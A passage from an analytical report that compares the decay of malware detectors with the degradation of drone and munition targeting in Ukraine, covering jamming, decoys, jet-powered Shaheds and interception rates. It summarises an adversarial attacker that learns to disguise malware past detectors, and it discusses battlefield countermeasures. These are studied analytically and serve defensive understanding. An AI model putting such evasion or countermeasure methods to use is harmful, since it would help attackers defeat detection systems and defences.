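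These simulations are somewhat optimistic because they give the detector correct labels at the end of each month, while antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. A defender who waited for settled verdicts would always be about a year behind, and in the figures from Kan and colleagues a year's delay is roughly the difference between 0.72 and 0.51. Experts who examine apps themselves can work faster, but only on a few dozen apps a day.

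Letting the detector label the easy cases can save more labor. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) had experts label the most informative files, retrained the detector, and then added its most confident labels to the training data. On Android and Windows files, this cut manual labeling by up to 90%, with detection comparable to full labeling. The researchers acknowledge that wrong labels can enter the training data and reinforce the detector's errors. If an interceptor's detector confidently labeled a new drone as a bird, retraining on that label would teach it to ignore the drone.

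Defenders can also save effort by retraining only when the files they see have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining when an automatic check showed that new files no longer resembled earlier ones. The last approach was nearly as accurate as regular retraining and needed far fewer updates. The check works without labels, so a similar one could alert a weapon's developers before anyone has worked out which engagements failed and why, although it can't respond to a drone that the sensor never picked up.

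A newer approach, *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026), tries to avoid retraining. It runs each app for two minutes and has several language models judge the app's screens and actions, on the reasoning that aims such as extortion change much less than code does. On apps from 2017 to 2021, it was right 89% of the time, against 85% for the best conventional detector trained on apps up to 2016, but its F1 was lower, at 80% against 85%. The published error figures imply that about a quarter of the apps in its test were malicious, compared with half for the conventional detectors. On an even mix, its F1 would be about 87%, so it may have been slightly better on both measures. A chase lasts seconds or minutes, which leaves little time for this kind of analysis, but the idea of judging by what an adversary cannot easily change also applies to aircraft.

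### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Between updates, a detector can decline to judge apps that are unlike anything in its training data. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, developed a method for this called Transcendent. When the detector labels a new app harmless, the method calculates how unusual the app is for a harmless one, and then finds the share of known harmless apps that are at least as unusual:

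$$p=\frac{\text{number of known apps at least as unusual as the new one}}{\text{number of known apps}}$$

If only 3 of 1,000 known harmless apps are as unusual as the new one, $p$ is 0.003. When the detector's verdict is "malicious," the method compares the app with known malware instead. If $p$ is below a threshold chosen in advance, the system withholds the verdict and sets the app aside for an expert.

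Drebin became worse than random guessing in less than a year when it had to classify every app. When the system could reject apps instead of classifying them, F1 on the remaining apps stayed above 0.8 for two years in two versions of the method and was higher in a third. The system rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and more as time went on. In the first two versions, all the rejected malware would otherwise have got past the detector.

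When Barbero and colleagues rejected apps based on the detector's own confidence scores, the four-year AUT of one version rose only from 0.46 to 0.53, compared with a rise from 0.48 to 0.83 using $p$. A trained model can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in its training data, so a high score on a weapon's display is weak evidence that the object resembles anything in that data. Barbero and colleagues also found that the system tended to reject more malware in the months when the plain detector did worse, while its rejections of harmless apps stayed fairly steady. They conclude that changes in malware caused most of the decay.

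When Kan and colleagues later applied one version of Transcendent to Drebin, the four-year AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, although the system set aside about 20 apps a day. In the original test, the same version raised the AUT from 0.44 to 0.76. The two tests used almost the same apps, but Kan and colleagues gave Drebin fewer inputs, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup. Both scores exclude the apps that the system set aside, which someone still has to deal with.

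### Drift and deliberate evasion

All of these tests used whatever malware its developers had released. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) added an attacker that works against a particular detector. The attacker is a program that learns by reinforcement how to disguise malware with pieces of harmless apps and when to submit the result. It practices on a substitute detector and then receives only a verdict, malicious or harmless, from the real one.

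Across seven types of detector, the attack got 78.8% of the malware through within twenty submissions, and needed about seven on average. Submitting samples that had already fooled the attacker's substitute detector, without adjusting them, worked only 43.3% of the time. When the substitute and the real detector had the same design and inputs, the attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time. This rate did not fall when the two had trained on data from different periods, so newer training data did not remove the weakness.

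McFadden and colleagues then followed several kinds of detector for three years. Ordinary retraining used 400 selected apps a month. Hardening, or adversarial training, trains a detector on malware that the attacker has disguised. The detection score is a variant of AUT that runs from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Detection score on ordinary apps | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 93.9% |
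| Ordinary monthly retraining | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary retraining | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Retrained on both ordinary and disguised apps | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Retraining almost doubled the detection score but did little to stop the attacker. Hardening the detector did stop the attacker, but it had little effect on drift, and ordinary retraining afterward removed part of the protection. McFadden and colleagues conclude that drift and attacks are "largely orthogonal" problems, meaning that solving one does not solve the other, and that defenders have to keep working on both.

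The attackers in this comparison kept the methods they had learned at the start, so the near-zero success rates don't show how the detectors would do against an attacker who kept learning. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. In another, against detectors hardened with half of the available disguises, an attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while an attacker with all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time. The Go program KataGo had a similar problem. Its added training worked against the original adversary but not against a newly trained one.

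### How far the comparison with weapons holds

The comparison with malware detectors works best for learned perception, which is also the main known use of learning in Ukrainian weapons. Like a malware detector, an interceptor's detector learns from past labeled examples to separate targets from everything else. Developers can therefore test it the same way, by training on older data and testing on newer data. A developer who shuffles frames from the same flights into both the training and test sets will get the same kind of inflated score that Pendlebury and colleagues found.

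Labels are harder to compare. The malware studies had more than 1,000 apps in most months, while a defender may have only a handful of recordings of a new drone. Someone should label all of so small a set, so selective labeling saves little effort. But a defender who recovers wreckage may identify a new drone within days, whereas antivirus verdicts can take a year to settle. Retraining can also be quick, as it was for the Zvook microphone network, which used a week of new recordings. A military therefore cannot use the malware figures to predict how many months a detector will last.

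Probing a weapon costs much more than probing a malware detector. *REPLICANT* reports an average of seven submissions, which would mean seven drones. A country that launches drones in large numbers could afford that. It would be harder to build a substitute for the weapon to practice on and to learn why a drone did not arrive, whereas a malware author gets a clear result every time. Even so, an enemy can notice over many flights that one type of drone gets through more often.

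Aircraft are also harder to disguise than software. An app's author can add harmless code with almost no effect on how the app runs, while anything added to a drone makes it heavier or reduces its range or speed. As with maneuvers, a defender may be able to list most of the possible changes and train against them. That protection should last longer than it does in software, but it would still fail when the enemy introduced a change that wasn't on the list, such as a new engine, much as the hardened detectors failed once the attacker had twice as many disguises.

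The steady false-alarm rate in LAMDA is the least safe finding to apply to weapons. Harmless Android apps may have changed slowly, but friendly forces replace their drones during a war, and Canale's experiment with unfamiliar software tools shows how quickly false alarms can multiply when harmless things change. Even a steady rate can be too high. If a sensor picks up 1,000 birds and friendly drones for every enemy drone, a false-positive rate of 1.3% produces 13 wrong targets for each real one. F1 counts missing a malicious app and flagging a harmless one as equally bad, so it is a poor score for a weapon that might hit friendly or civilian aircraft.

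Rejection is also riskier for an interceptor than for a malware detector. A suspicious app can stay in quarantine until an expert has time to review it, but an interceptor that delays a decision for a minute may let an attack drone through. The measure of unfamiliarity would still be useful as a warning to an operator who has the time and attention to act on it.

A malware detector judges each file separately, so a mistake about one file doesn't affect the next. An interceptor's camera may supply 30 frames a second, which can give even a weak detector many chances to spot a target. If it missed half the frames at random, the chance of missing 30 in a row would be about one in a billion. But a new shape or paint scheme affects every frame, so the detector may miss all 30 for the same reason. With a cloned steering policy, each error also changes what the camera records next. The malware records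 don't include this effect, so they can't be used to estimate how fast such a policy would decay.

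## Jamming and countermeasures against strike weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides a few dated cases in which weapons that strike ground targets became less effective. These declines took weeks or months, while malware detectors decay over months and years. Most of the declines involved satellite or radio signals. No public source shows that any of these weapons copies a human operator's actions, and some use no machine learning. The cases are therefore evidence of how fast an enemy can find a countermeasure, not of how fragile behavior cloning is.

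### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to its target's coordinates. When Ukraine first fired it, 70% of the shells hit their targets, but six weeks later only 6% did, according to the *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), written testimony to a subcommittee of the U.S. House Armed Services Committee. The average number of shells needed per hit therefore rose from about 1.4 to about 17.

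Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, used the example to argue that the Pentagon updates its software too slowly. At the hearing on March 13, 2024, he said the same fall had taken "a few months," according to the official transcript, *Too Critical to Fail* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024). The written statement credits the figures to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, but cites no publication that could settle the timing.

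A second account supports the longer period. The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments by Ukraine's military command, which put the hit rate at more than 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later. Observers watched where the shells landed, but crews fired far fewer toward the end and many landed unseen, so the Ukrainian analysts called the precise success rate unclear. Both accounts may also draw on the same Ukrainian data. The hit rate very likely fell steeply within months, but the six-week figure rests on a single sentence that its author contradicted the same day.

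Both accounts blame Russian jamming. GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies. The Post describes the interference as a cone rising from each jammer, which can affect any guided munition that flies through it. The shell had not changed, and its designers knew which signal it needed, so the cause was easier to find than it would be for a neural network.

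Crews gave up on Excalibur partly because of jamming, but also because each shell required time-consuming calculations and programming. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and the Post found no clear explanation for those.

### Guided bombs and rockets

The JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs dropped from aircraft, is the best-dated example of a countermeasure followed by a repair. According to the assessments obtained by The Washington Post, Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023, which surprised Russian forces. Within weeks the success rate dropped, and bombs missed by 20 meters to more than a kilometer. In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems that resisted jamming better. Russian forces then stepped up their countermeasures, and the success rate reached its lowest point in July.

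The JDAM repair arrived about three months after the bomb was first used. The bomb's hit rate fell to a new low about two months later, but it was above 60% for much of the year. Ukraine kept using the JDAM because the manufacturer could patch it, whereas the United States stopped delivering Excalibur because of its failure rate. A senior American defense official told the Post that repairs sometimes took only hours or days but gave no examples, and Ukrainian officials complained of bureaucratic delays.

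How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on the target. One senior Ukrainian official said jamming had made HIMARS, an American launcher for guided rockets, "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could push them 15 meters or more off course. Such a miss may still destroy a large ammunition depot, but a rocket that misses a pontoon bridge by ten meters lands in the water.

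Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 small bombs dropped from aircraft struck their targets, but Ukrainian officials called a ground-launched weapon built around the same bomb ineffective. The Pentagon's acquisition chief blamed jamming, tactics and logistics for the failure of an unnamed weapon, which outside experts took to be the ground-launched version. The 90% figure dates from early in the air-dropped bomb's use, as Ukraine received it in November 2023 and its military command finished the last of the assessments in April 2024. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

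Weapons that can navigate without satellites have done better. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile compares the ground below with a stored map of its route, and Ukrainian officials found it less susceptible to jamming, though Russian air defenses shot some down. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that laser-guided artillery shells are invulnerable to jamming and that Ukrainian units value them for hitting dug-in positions.

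### Radio links and frequency changes

Most small strike drones depend on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back. A jammer on the control frequency can cut the pilot off, and one response is to change frequency. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control systems, adapted from civilian ones, that alert the pilot to jamming, switch channels automatically and use more than one receiver. The pattern of frequency changes is predictable by design, so Russian forces could in theory imitate the signal and deceive the drone. They have had more success broadcasting noise over a wide band, but even that has not put Ukraine's small-drone fleet out of action.

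According to Patt's written testimony, a unit has to reprogram or replace a radio after about three months, but the transcript gives "about 3 weeks." The written testimony also gives a figure for new weapons, which stay at their peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. This could be consistent with either figure for radios, because one Russian unit might find a way to jam a new frequency within two weeks, but it might take much longer for enough jammers to use that method along the whole front.

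Later estimates mostly concern how fast developers respond. At CSIS's May 2025 event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones, said that the cycle of research, development and testing had shrunk from years to weeks, or several months at most. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia turns combat experience with its Geran attack drones into production changes within weeks. At an April 2026 event, published as CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, Kateryna Bondar said Ukraine was adapting its tactics and technology "almost in real time." These are expert judgments, not measurements. They support a cycle of weeks but don't show that it became shorter between 2024 and 2026.

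Patt also compared Ukrainian drone units. Those with their own programmers achieved about 50% "efficiency," while units that waited for companies to change the software struggled to reach 20%. The testimony does not define efficiency. Faster updates could explain the gap, but units with programmers may also have better pilots and more money.

Neither side keeps an advantage for long, because many parts are commercial and each side copies what works. CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists this fast cycle of innovation and imitation among the reasons drones have not given either army a decisive edge.

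### Fiber-optic drones

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Armies have used wire-guided munitions for decades, and the drone version spread because it was simple. Russian forces began causing serious problems with these drones in mid-2024, and Ukraine was still trying to catch up with Russian production a year later, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

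Both sides had already been working on machine vision to counter jamming. The institute thinks that Russian developers built fiber-optic drones in parallel to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that weak guidance algorithms were holding machine vision back. Bondar said at the CSIS event in May 2025 that the main purpose of AI on these drones was to overcome jamming, but that it took a lot of resources and development, so Ukrainian developers turned to the much simpler fiber-optic cable.

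Ukrainian manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometers for drones controlled by cable, but the spool is heavy and leaves less room for explosives. If something cuts the cable, the pilot loses the drone. But the pilot gets a clearer picture than by radio and keeps control until impact. A pilot who notices a decoy or an unfamiliar vehicle can react during the same flight, without waiting for anyone to retrain a model.

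Frontline jammers have lost some of their value as a result. In Dragoman's *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*, a translated Ukrainian article from mid-2026, the commander of an electronic-warfare company recalls noticing a year earlier that these systems were rapidly becoming less useful. But radio-controlled drones were still vulnerable, and in October 2025 Watling found that jamming could effectively close an area to them.

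Russian forces also adapted by attacking the pilots. A pilot has to stay in one place while flying, and Watling reports that the enemy can find and strike pilots even if they use fiber-optic cable. This threat has pushed pilots farther from the front and shortened their drones' reach beyond it. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes drone control centers as the main tactical target for Rubicon, a group of Russian drone units that change their tactics quickly. In August 2026, Forces News reported that a RUSI study also found that Rubicon hunts drone operators and electronic-warfare systems. A new frequency or a better cable doesn't protect pilots from these attacks, so both armies still have a reason to develop drones that need less piloting.

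### Terminal guidance by machine vision

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video intercepted by Russian forces from a Ukrainian drone using terminal guidance. The drone loses its signal several times on the way. A menu then appears on the pilot's screen, saying that the software is waiting for a target. Six seconds later the drone locks on, the word "Aim" changes to "Attacking," and the drone flies to the chosen point by itself.

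The interception matters for tactical drift because the video shows the enemy when the software locks on, what it locks onto and at what stage it fails, as well as whether the drone hit or missed.

Estimates of how often strikes succeed differ more for strikes without AI guidance than for strikes with it. Bondar's study for CSIS reports success rates of 10% to 20% without autonomous guidance and 70% to 80% with it. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the U.S. Army War College, gives 30% to 50% without AI and about 80% with it. The improvement ranges from less than double to eightfold, depending on which figures are compared. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites an improvement of up to fourfold for inexperienced pilots. This may not be a separate estimate, since Bondar's study gives a similar multiple.

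Experienced pilots are much less enthusiastic. One drone commander told Watling that pilots would never use "pixel lock," in which the software follows a patch of the picture, as long as they had video. Against most targets, it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness." It helped mainly against air-defense systems, antennas and enemy drones, whose outlines are fairly regular.

These views are compatible if one compares terminal guidance with the usual result of a jammed link, a lost drone, and the other compares it with a skilled pilot who has working video and can choose where to hit. The success rates in Bondar's study count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, and the software in the intercepted footage could not aim for a vehicle's weak points. That is a serious limitation against tanks, since Watling reports that a suitably modified armored vehicle can survive 10 to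 15 hits from first-person-view drones with repairable damage.

The software also has to recognize the target before the link fails. According to Bondar, the range at which it could do so had grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat and two kilometers in good conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognize targets at 500 meters. Litnarovych wrote in 2026 that drones use machine vision in the last several hundred meters, which is closer to the manufacturer's account.

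Russian forces can exploit this gap without knowing anything about the recognition model. The head of the Ukrainian drone company complained that the Russians placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. If a drone loses contact five kilometers from a target that its software can recognize only from 500 meters, terminal guidance never begins. More training footage wouldn't help unless it extended the software's recognition range. The drone would need a better camera, a stronger link or a way to navigate the remaining distance by itself.

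### The Lancet's lock-on failures

The Lancet is a Russian attack drone that can circle over an area before diving at a target. Russian forces began using versions with machine vision in the second half of 2023. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the automatic lock-on mode had problems that winter. Combat footage published in late January 2024 shows a Lancet locking onto an armored vehicle, turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris.

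The institute doesn't say why the drone turned away. The debris may have matched the software's stored image of the target better than the vehicle did, or the software may have lost the vehicle as the view changed during the dive. There is no evidence that Ukrainian troops caused the error. The video shows that lock-on could fail in combat, but it isn't an example of tactical drift, and one video isn't enough to estimate how often lock-on failed.

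Other footage seemed to show Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets. That is weak evidence that camouflage worked, because armies choose which videos to publish and a hidden vehicle may never appear in one. In February 2024, some Western experts questioned whether the drones could reliably recognize objects at all.

Similar problems persisted the following year. In May 2025, the manufacturer told the institute that machine vision was still "raw" after almost two years of testing. It generally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but quadcopters had trouble getting close enough to their targets and following moving ones.

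### Decoys and camouflage

Camouflage is meant to cause false negatives in target recognition, and decoys false positives. In a study for CSIS, Bondar writes that recognition software can see through some decoys and camouflage that would fool a person, but that models need continuous new data from the battlefield because enemies refine their methods. She adds that drones still have difficulty tracking some targets, including camouflaged and fast-moving ones. No public figures comparable to the Excalibur or JDAM record show a model's hit rate before and after a new type of decoy appeared.

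Russian troops may have had little reason to design decoys specifically to fool software, because machine vision was rare until recently. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was yet using AI-equipped drones on a large scale.

By mid-2026, however, automatic target recognition and navigation aids had become routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Jack," the National Guard developer, also lists automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual locking as the kinds of autonomy in use. Decoys made to fool these functions become more worthwhile as more drones rely on them, so the scarcity of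 documented cases up to 2025 is a poor guide to what will follow.

Some concealment works against both people and software. Watling reports that Russian soldiers who infiltrate Ukrainian positions carry thermal sheeting or tents. Ukrainian units usually begin assaults at thermal crossover, when the ground and the objects on it are at similar temperatures and so show little contrast in a thermal image, and they prefer to attack in bad weather. Neither side needs to know how the other's software works to use these methods. If a model was trained mostly on clear thermal images, an enemy can cause a distribution shift just by choosing when to attack.

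A successful decoy can also corrupt the records developers rely on. If a drone destroys a dummy tank and nobody notices the mistake, the video counts as a hit and may enter the training archive labeled as a tank. The next model would then learn to treat the decoy as a target. Correcting the label should help, but a model retrained to ignore dummies may also ignore some real tanks. Any change in what a weapon attacks can also raise the question of whether it needs a new legal review.

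Decoys are more dangerous when nobody confirms the target. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a new Russian drone that selects its own targets and can strike without an operator's approval, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six, with different-colored wings so the drones could recognize each other. *Defining Autonomy* describes a Russian drone called the V2U as the closest anyone has come to full onboard autonomy. If such a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, there is no pilot to notice the error.

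### How much faster updates help

An invented example shows how much the time between updates can matter. A newly updated model recognizes 90% of its targets. As the enemy adapts, the rate falls steadily by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 30%, where it stays. Each update restores it to 90%, and the enemy starts again. With $T$ weeks between updates, the average recognition rate in percent is

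$$A(T)=\begin{cases}90-5T & \text{if } T\le 6,\\[4pt] 30+\dfrac{180}{T} & \text{if } T>6.\end{cases}$$

With updates every two weeks, the rate falls from 90% to 70% and averages 80%. With updates every eight weeks, it averages 60% over the first six weeks and then stays at 30% for the last two, which gives

$$\frac{6\times 60+2\times 30}{8}=52.5\%.$$

| Weeks between updates | Average recognition rate |
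|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 52.5% |
| 12 | 45% |
| 26 | 37% |

A fall of ten points a week is close to the Excalibur decline in Patt's written testimony, which was 64 points in six weeks. If the decline took three months, as in Patt's spoken version, the rate was about five points a week. With updates every eight weeks, the average would be 70% rather than 52.5%, a large difference for anyone planning a retraining schedule.

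The example also assumes that each update is current when it arrives. Suppose that collecting footage, labeling it and testing the new model take three weeks, during which the enemy keeps adapting. Each update then starts at 60% instead of 90%. Even with updates every two weeks, the rate moves between 60% and 40% and averages 50%, slightly less than with fresh updates every eight weeks. A developer who releases updates more often without shortening this preparation gains much less than the table shows.

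Real enemies don't adapt at a steady rate. They may save a new decoy for the start of an offensive, when a sudden failure would do the most damage. Good average performance over the preceding months would not help the units facing the decoy. Retraining may also fail to restore the original performance, as happened with the malware detectors. A pilot who still has video can respond sooner by switching off the lock and steering by hand, but heavy jamming may make that impossible.

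## Interceptor drones against changing Russian attack drones

Ukraine's air defenses, unlike its strike campaign, faced a target that changed. In the winter of 2025–26, Ukraine reportedly shot down nearly every propeller-driven Shahed. Russia then turned to jet-powered versions, and by the end of August 2026 about one drone in five was getting past the defenses. By early December, Ukraine was stopping about 80% of the jet-powered drones. The timing makes this a rough natural experiment, although several things changed at once. Nearly all the counts come from Ukraine, which has reasons to make its defenses look strong to its citizens and underequipped to its allies.

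### Interceptors before the jets

In the autumn of 2025, Russia mostly attacked in large waves at night. British Defence Intelligence counted about 5,300 launches that October, with 400 to 650 drones on the heaviest nights, according to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 8 November 2025* (2025). Interceptor drones were still a secondary defense. Over two weeks in November, the STING, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, accounted for almost 17% of the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down, according to Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report*.

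Ukraine then built and flew many more interceptors. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 95–98% of propeller-driven Shaheds that winter.

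That baseline is uncertain. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* gives a hit rate close to 20% for Russian drones in October 2025, so Ukraine stopped at most about 80% of them. More interceptors may explain part of the rise to 95–98%, but 15 points or more is a large increase for a few months, and the two figures may cover different sets of drones.

Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of May 11–17 and far fewer in the following weeks. Harasym and colleagues take the decline as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand. The Institute for the Study of War argues in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (2026), published by Critical Threats, that jet-powered drones did more damage per launch, so Russia could launch fewer drones over the summer and stockpile the rest for winter. Both explanations may be partly right, since Russia had more reason to invest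 in jets once its older drones stopped getting through.

### Cameras, lights and evasive turns

Before the jets arrived in large numbers, Russia tried cheaper changes to the propeller-driven Shahed. Late in 2025, Ukrainians found rear-facing cameras and extra antennas on downed drones. Militarnyi's *New Cameras and Antennas Found on Downed Shaheds* suggests that Russia may have wanted to see interceptors approaching from behind, map their routes, or test evasive maneuvers.

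Shaheds began to maneuver when interceptors came near, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert and government adviser quoted in Ukrinform's *Shahed drones begin maneuvering when interceptor drones approach*. Beskrestnov thought a camera might trigger the turn. A soldier who goes by Odesit gives a similar account in *How Ukraine’s air defence warriors take aim at Putin’s drone swarms*. Odesit's unit had downed 60 to 70 Shaheds in six weeks with semi-autonomous, heat-seeking interceptors when the Shaheds started to dodge just before impact. Odesit believed the Russians had tried the change there first because the unit was so successful.

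These are real counterparts to the turning intruders in the invented example, and they come closest to testing automated guidance against an enemy who adapts to it. But neither account gives hit rates from before and after the change. There is also no sign that the interceptors learned their steering from pilots, and a heat-seeking weapon can use a fixed guidance law instead.

On January 2, 2026, Beskrestnov reported an infrared spotlight on a Shahed, which he thought was meant to dazzle interceptor drones and aircraft. He also suggested that it might be a beacon for other drones with cameras, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Infrared spotlight detected on Russian Shahed drone, likely to evade Ukrainian interceptors* (2026). The light probably did little to interceptors that use thermal cameras, which record heat at much longer wavelengths. Militarnyi's *Russians Equipped Shahed with Infrared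 Searchlight to Blind Ukrainian Pilots* therefore concludes that these cameras would not see it at all. Night-vision devices amplify visible light and the infrared next to it, so the spotlight could dazzle aircraft crews wearing older night-vision goggles, but newer goggles have built-in protection.

Russia also modified its drones to threaten aircraft crews and disrupt radio links. After Ukrainians found a Shahed carrying a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile, Beskrestnov advised military pilots not to approach the drones head-on, Kyiv Post reported. In May, a Ukrainian defense official confirmed that Shaheds with onboard jammers had appeared in recent attacks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026). Jamming gives Ukraine a reason to automate the interceptor's final approach, as it does for strike drones.

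### Jets in small batches, all day

Unlike these changes, the jet-powered drones had a visible effect on the national figures. Russia launched 300 to 350 of them in June, about 1,500 in July, and 2,500 in August by the 30th, according to Beskrestnov's figures in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026). The new models fly at up to 600 kilometers per hour, more than three times as fast as the propeller-driven ones.

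Russia also changed the timing of its attacks. In late August it began sending three or four jets at Ukraine, and sometimes as many as ten, roughly every half hour throughout the day. Three or four every half hour is 144 to 192 a day, which, with a few larger batches, fits the Ukrainian Air Force's count of about 800 jets in four days. On August 27, Kyiv had 13 air-raid alerts totaling 15 hours.

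A batch of four drones is too small to overwhelm a city's defenses, but it forces crews to stay ready around the clock and brings daylight attacks to a defense that had mostly worked at night. A detector trained largely on night footage would face a distribution shift from the new schedule alone. *Fewer targets, more waves* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's view that jet drones also free Russia to concentrate its missiles, because these drones break through more reliably.

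*Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that greater speed can cut the reaction time of mobile fire groups, the crews who hunt drones with truck-mounted guns, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. That leaves a person almost no time to approve an attack. Speed explains only part of the reduction. A propeller-driven drone at 180 kilometers per hour covers three kilometers in a minute, and a jet at 600 kilometers per hour covers the same distance in 18 seconds. For a crew to have only six seconds, the jet must be just one kilometer away when they notice it, so the figure probably describes jets that also appear late because of their route or altitude.

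### Working out the rate against jets

On August 27, Ukraine shot down 88% of all incoming drones, and on August 31 only 79%. Meduza gives no separate rates for jets on those days, but it is possible to estimate one from the mix. If a share $p$ of the drones are jets, and Ukraine stops a share $j$ of the jets and $c$ of the others, the overall rate is

$$r = p\,j + (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad j=\frac{r-(1-p)\,c}{p}.$$

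About 800 of the 1,500 drones launched in the last four days of August were jets, which gives $p=0.53$. If Ukraine still stopped 96% of the others, as in winter, then

$$j=\frac{0.79-0.47\times0.96}{0.53}\approx 0.64.$$

This estimate depends on three uncertain assumptions: that the four-day mix applies to August 31, that the winter rate still held for propeller-driven drones, and that the overall rate counts the same drones as the mix. The mix can vary widely from day to day. On the night of October 7, only 46 of 130 drones (35%) were jets. The table shows how the estimated rate against jets changes with the first two assumptions, keeping the overall rate at 79%.

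| Rate against other drones | 35% jets | 53% jets | 61% jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| 96% | 47% | 64% | 68% |
| 89% | 60% | 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 77% | 78% | 78% |

Later counts suggest that jets were probably more than slightly harder to stop than propeller-driven drones, although the difference would be small if the real rate for propeller-driven drones was close to the 80% implied by the CSIS figure. The Institute for the Study of War puts the summer rate against jets at 50–60%, somewhat below the central estimate of 64%.

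The drop from 88% to 79% in four days could also have come from a larger share of jets among the drones Russia launched, even if the defenses got no worse. If Ukraine stopped 96% of propeller-driven drones and 64% of jets on both days, an increase in the share of jets from 25% to 53% would produce that drop. Anyone who watched only the overall rate could mistake this change for a sudden failure of the weapons.

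The method can be checked against October's figures, because the General Staff published separate rates for jet and conventional drones that month. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October* reports that Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, or 75%, with rates of 66% for jets and 89% for conventional drones. Those rates imply that about 61% of the drones, or roughly 3,900, were jets. The Air Force separately counted more than 4,000, which is close given that the rates are rounded.

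The two Ukrainian counts agree less well on the total. The Air Force's daily figures for October add up to 6,158 launches and 5,169 interceptions, a rate of 84%. The Air Force counted fewer launches than the General Staff, even though it includes several drone types that the General Staff leaves out, some of them decoys. Critical Threats found no clear reason for the discrepancy. The two rates differ by nine percentage points, as much as the fall at the end of August, so rates from different Ukrainian sources cannot be compared reliably.

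### The autumn recovery

At the end of August, Ukraine's defense minister said that the country had tested four possible interceptors against jet drones. Wild Hornets' faster model, the STING S, had its first kills by September 22. On September 28, President Zelensky said that Ukraine intercepted an average of 57% of jet drones in large attacks. Two days later, it stopped 146 of 174 in twelve daylight hours, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026) reported a rate of 83% for the next day.

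Ukraine intercepted an average of 66% of Russia's jet drones in October, even with two days of higher rates, so about a third still got through. Some units reported rates of about 80% (Euronews, *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress*, 2026). The rate for the Geran-4, one of the newer models, was nearly 60% (Murdoch, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, 2026). The national rate rose to 77% during a week in late November (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

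| Period in 2026 | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
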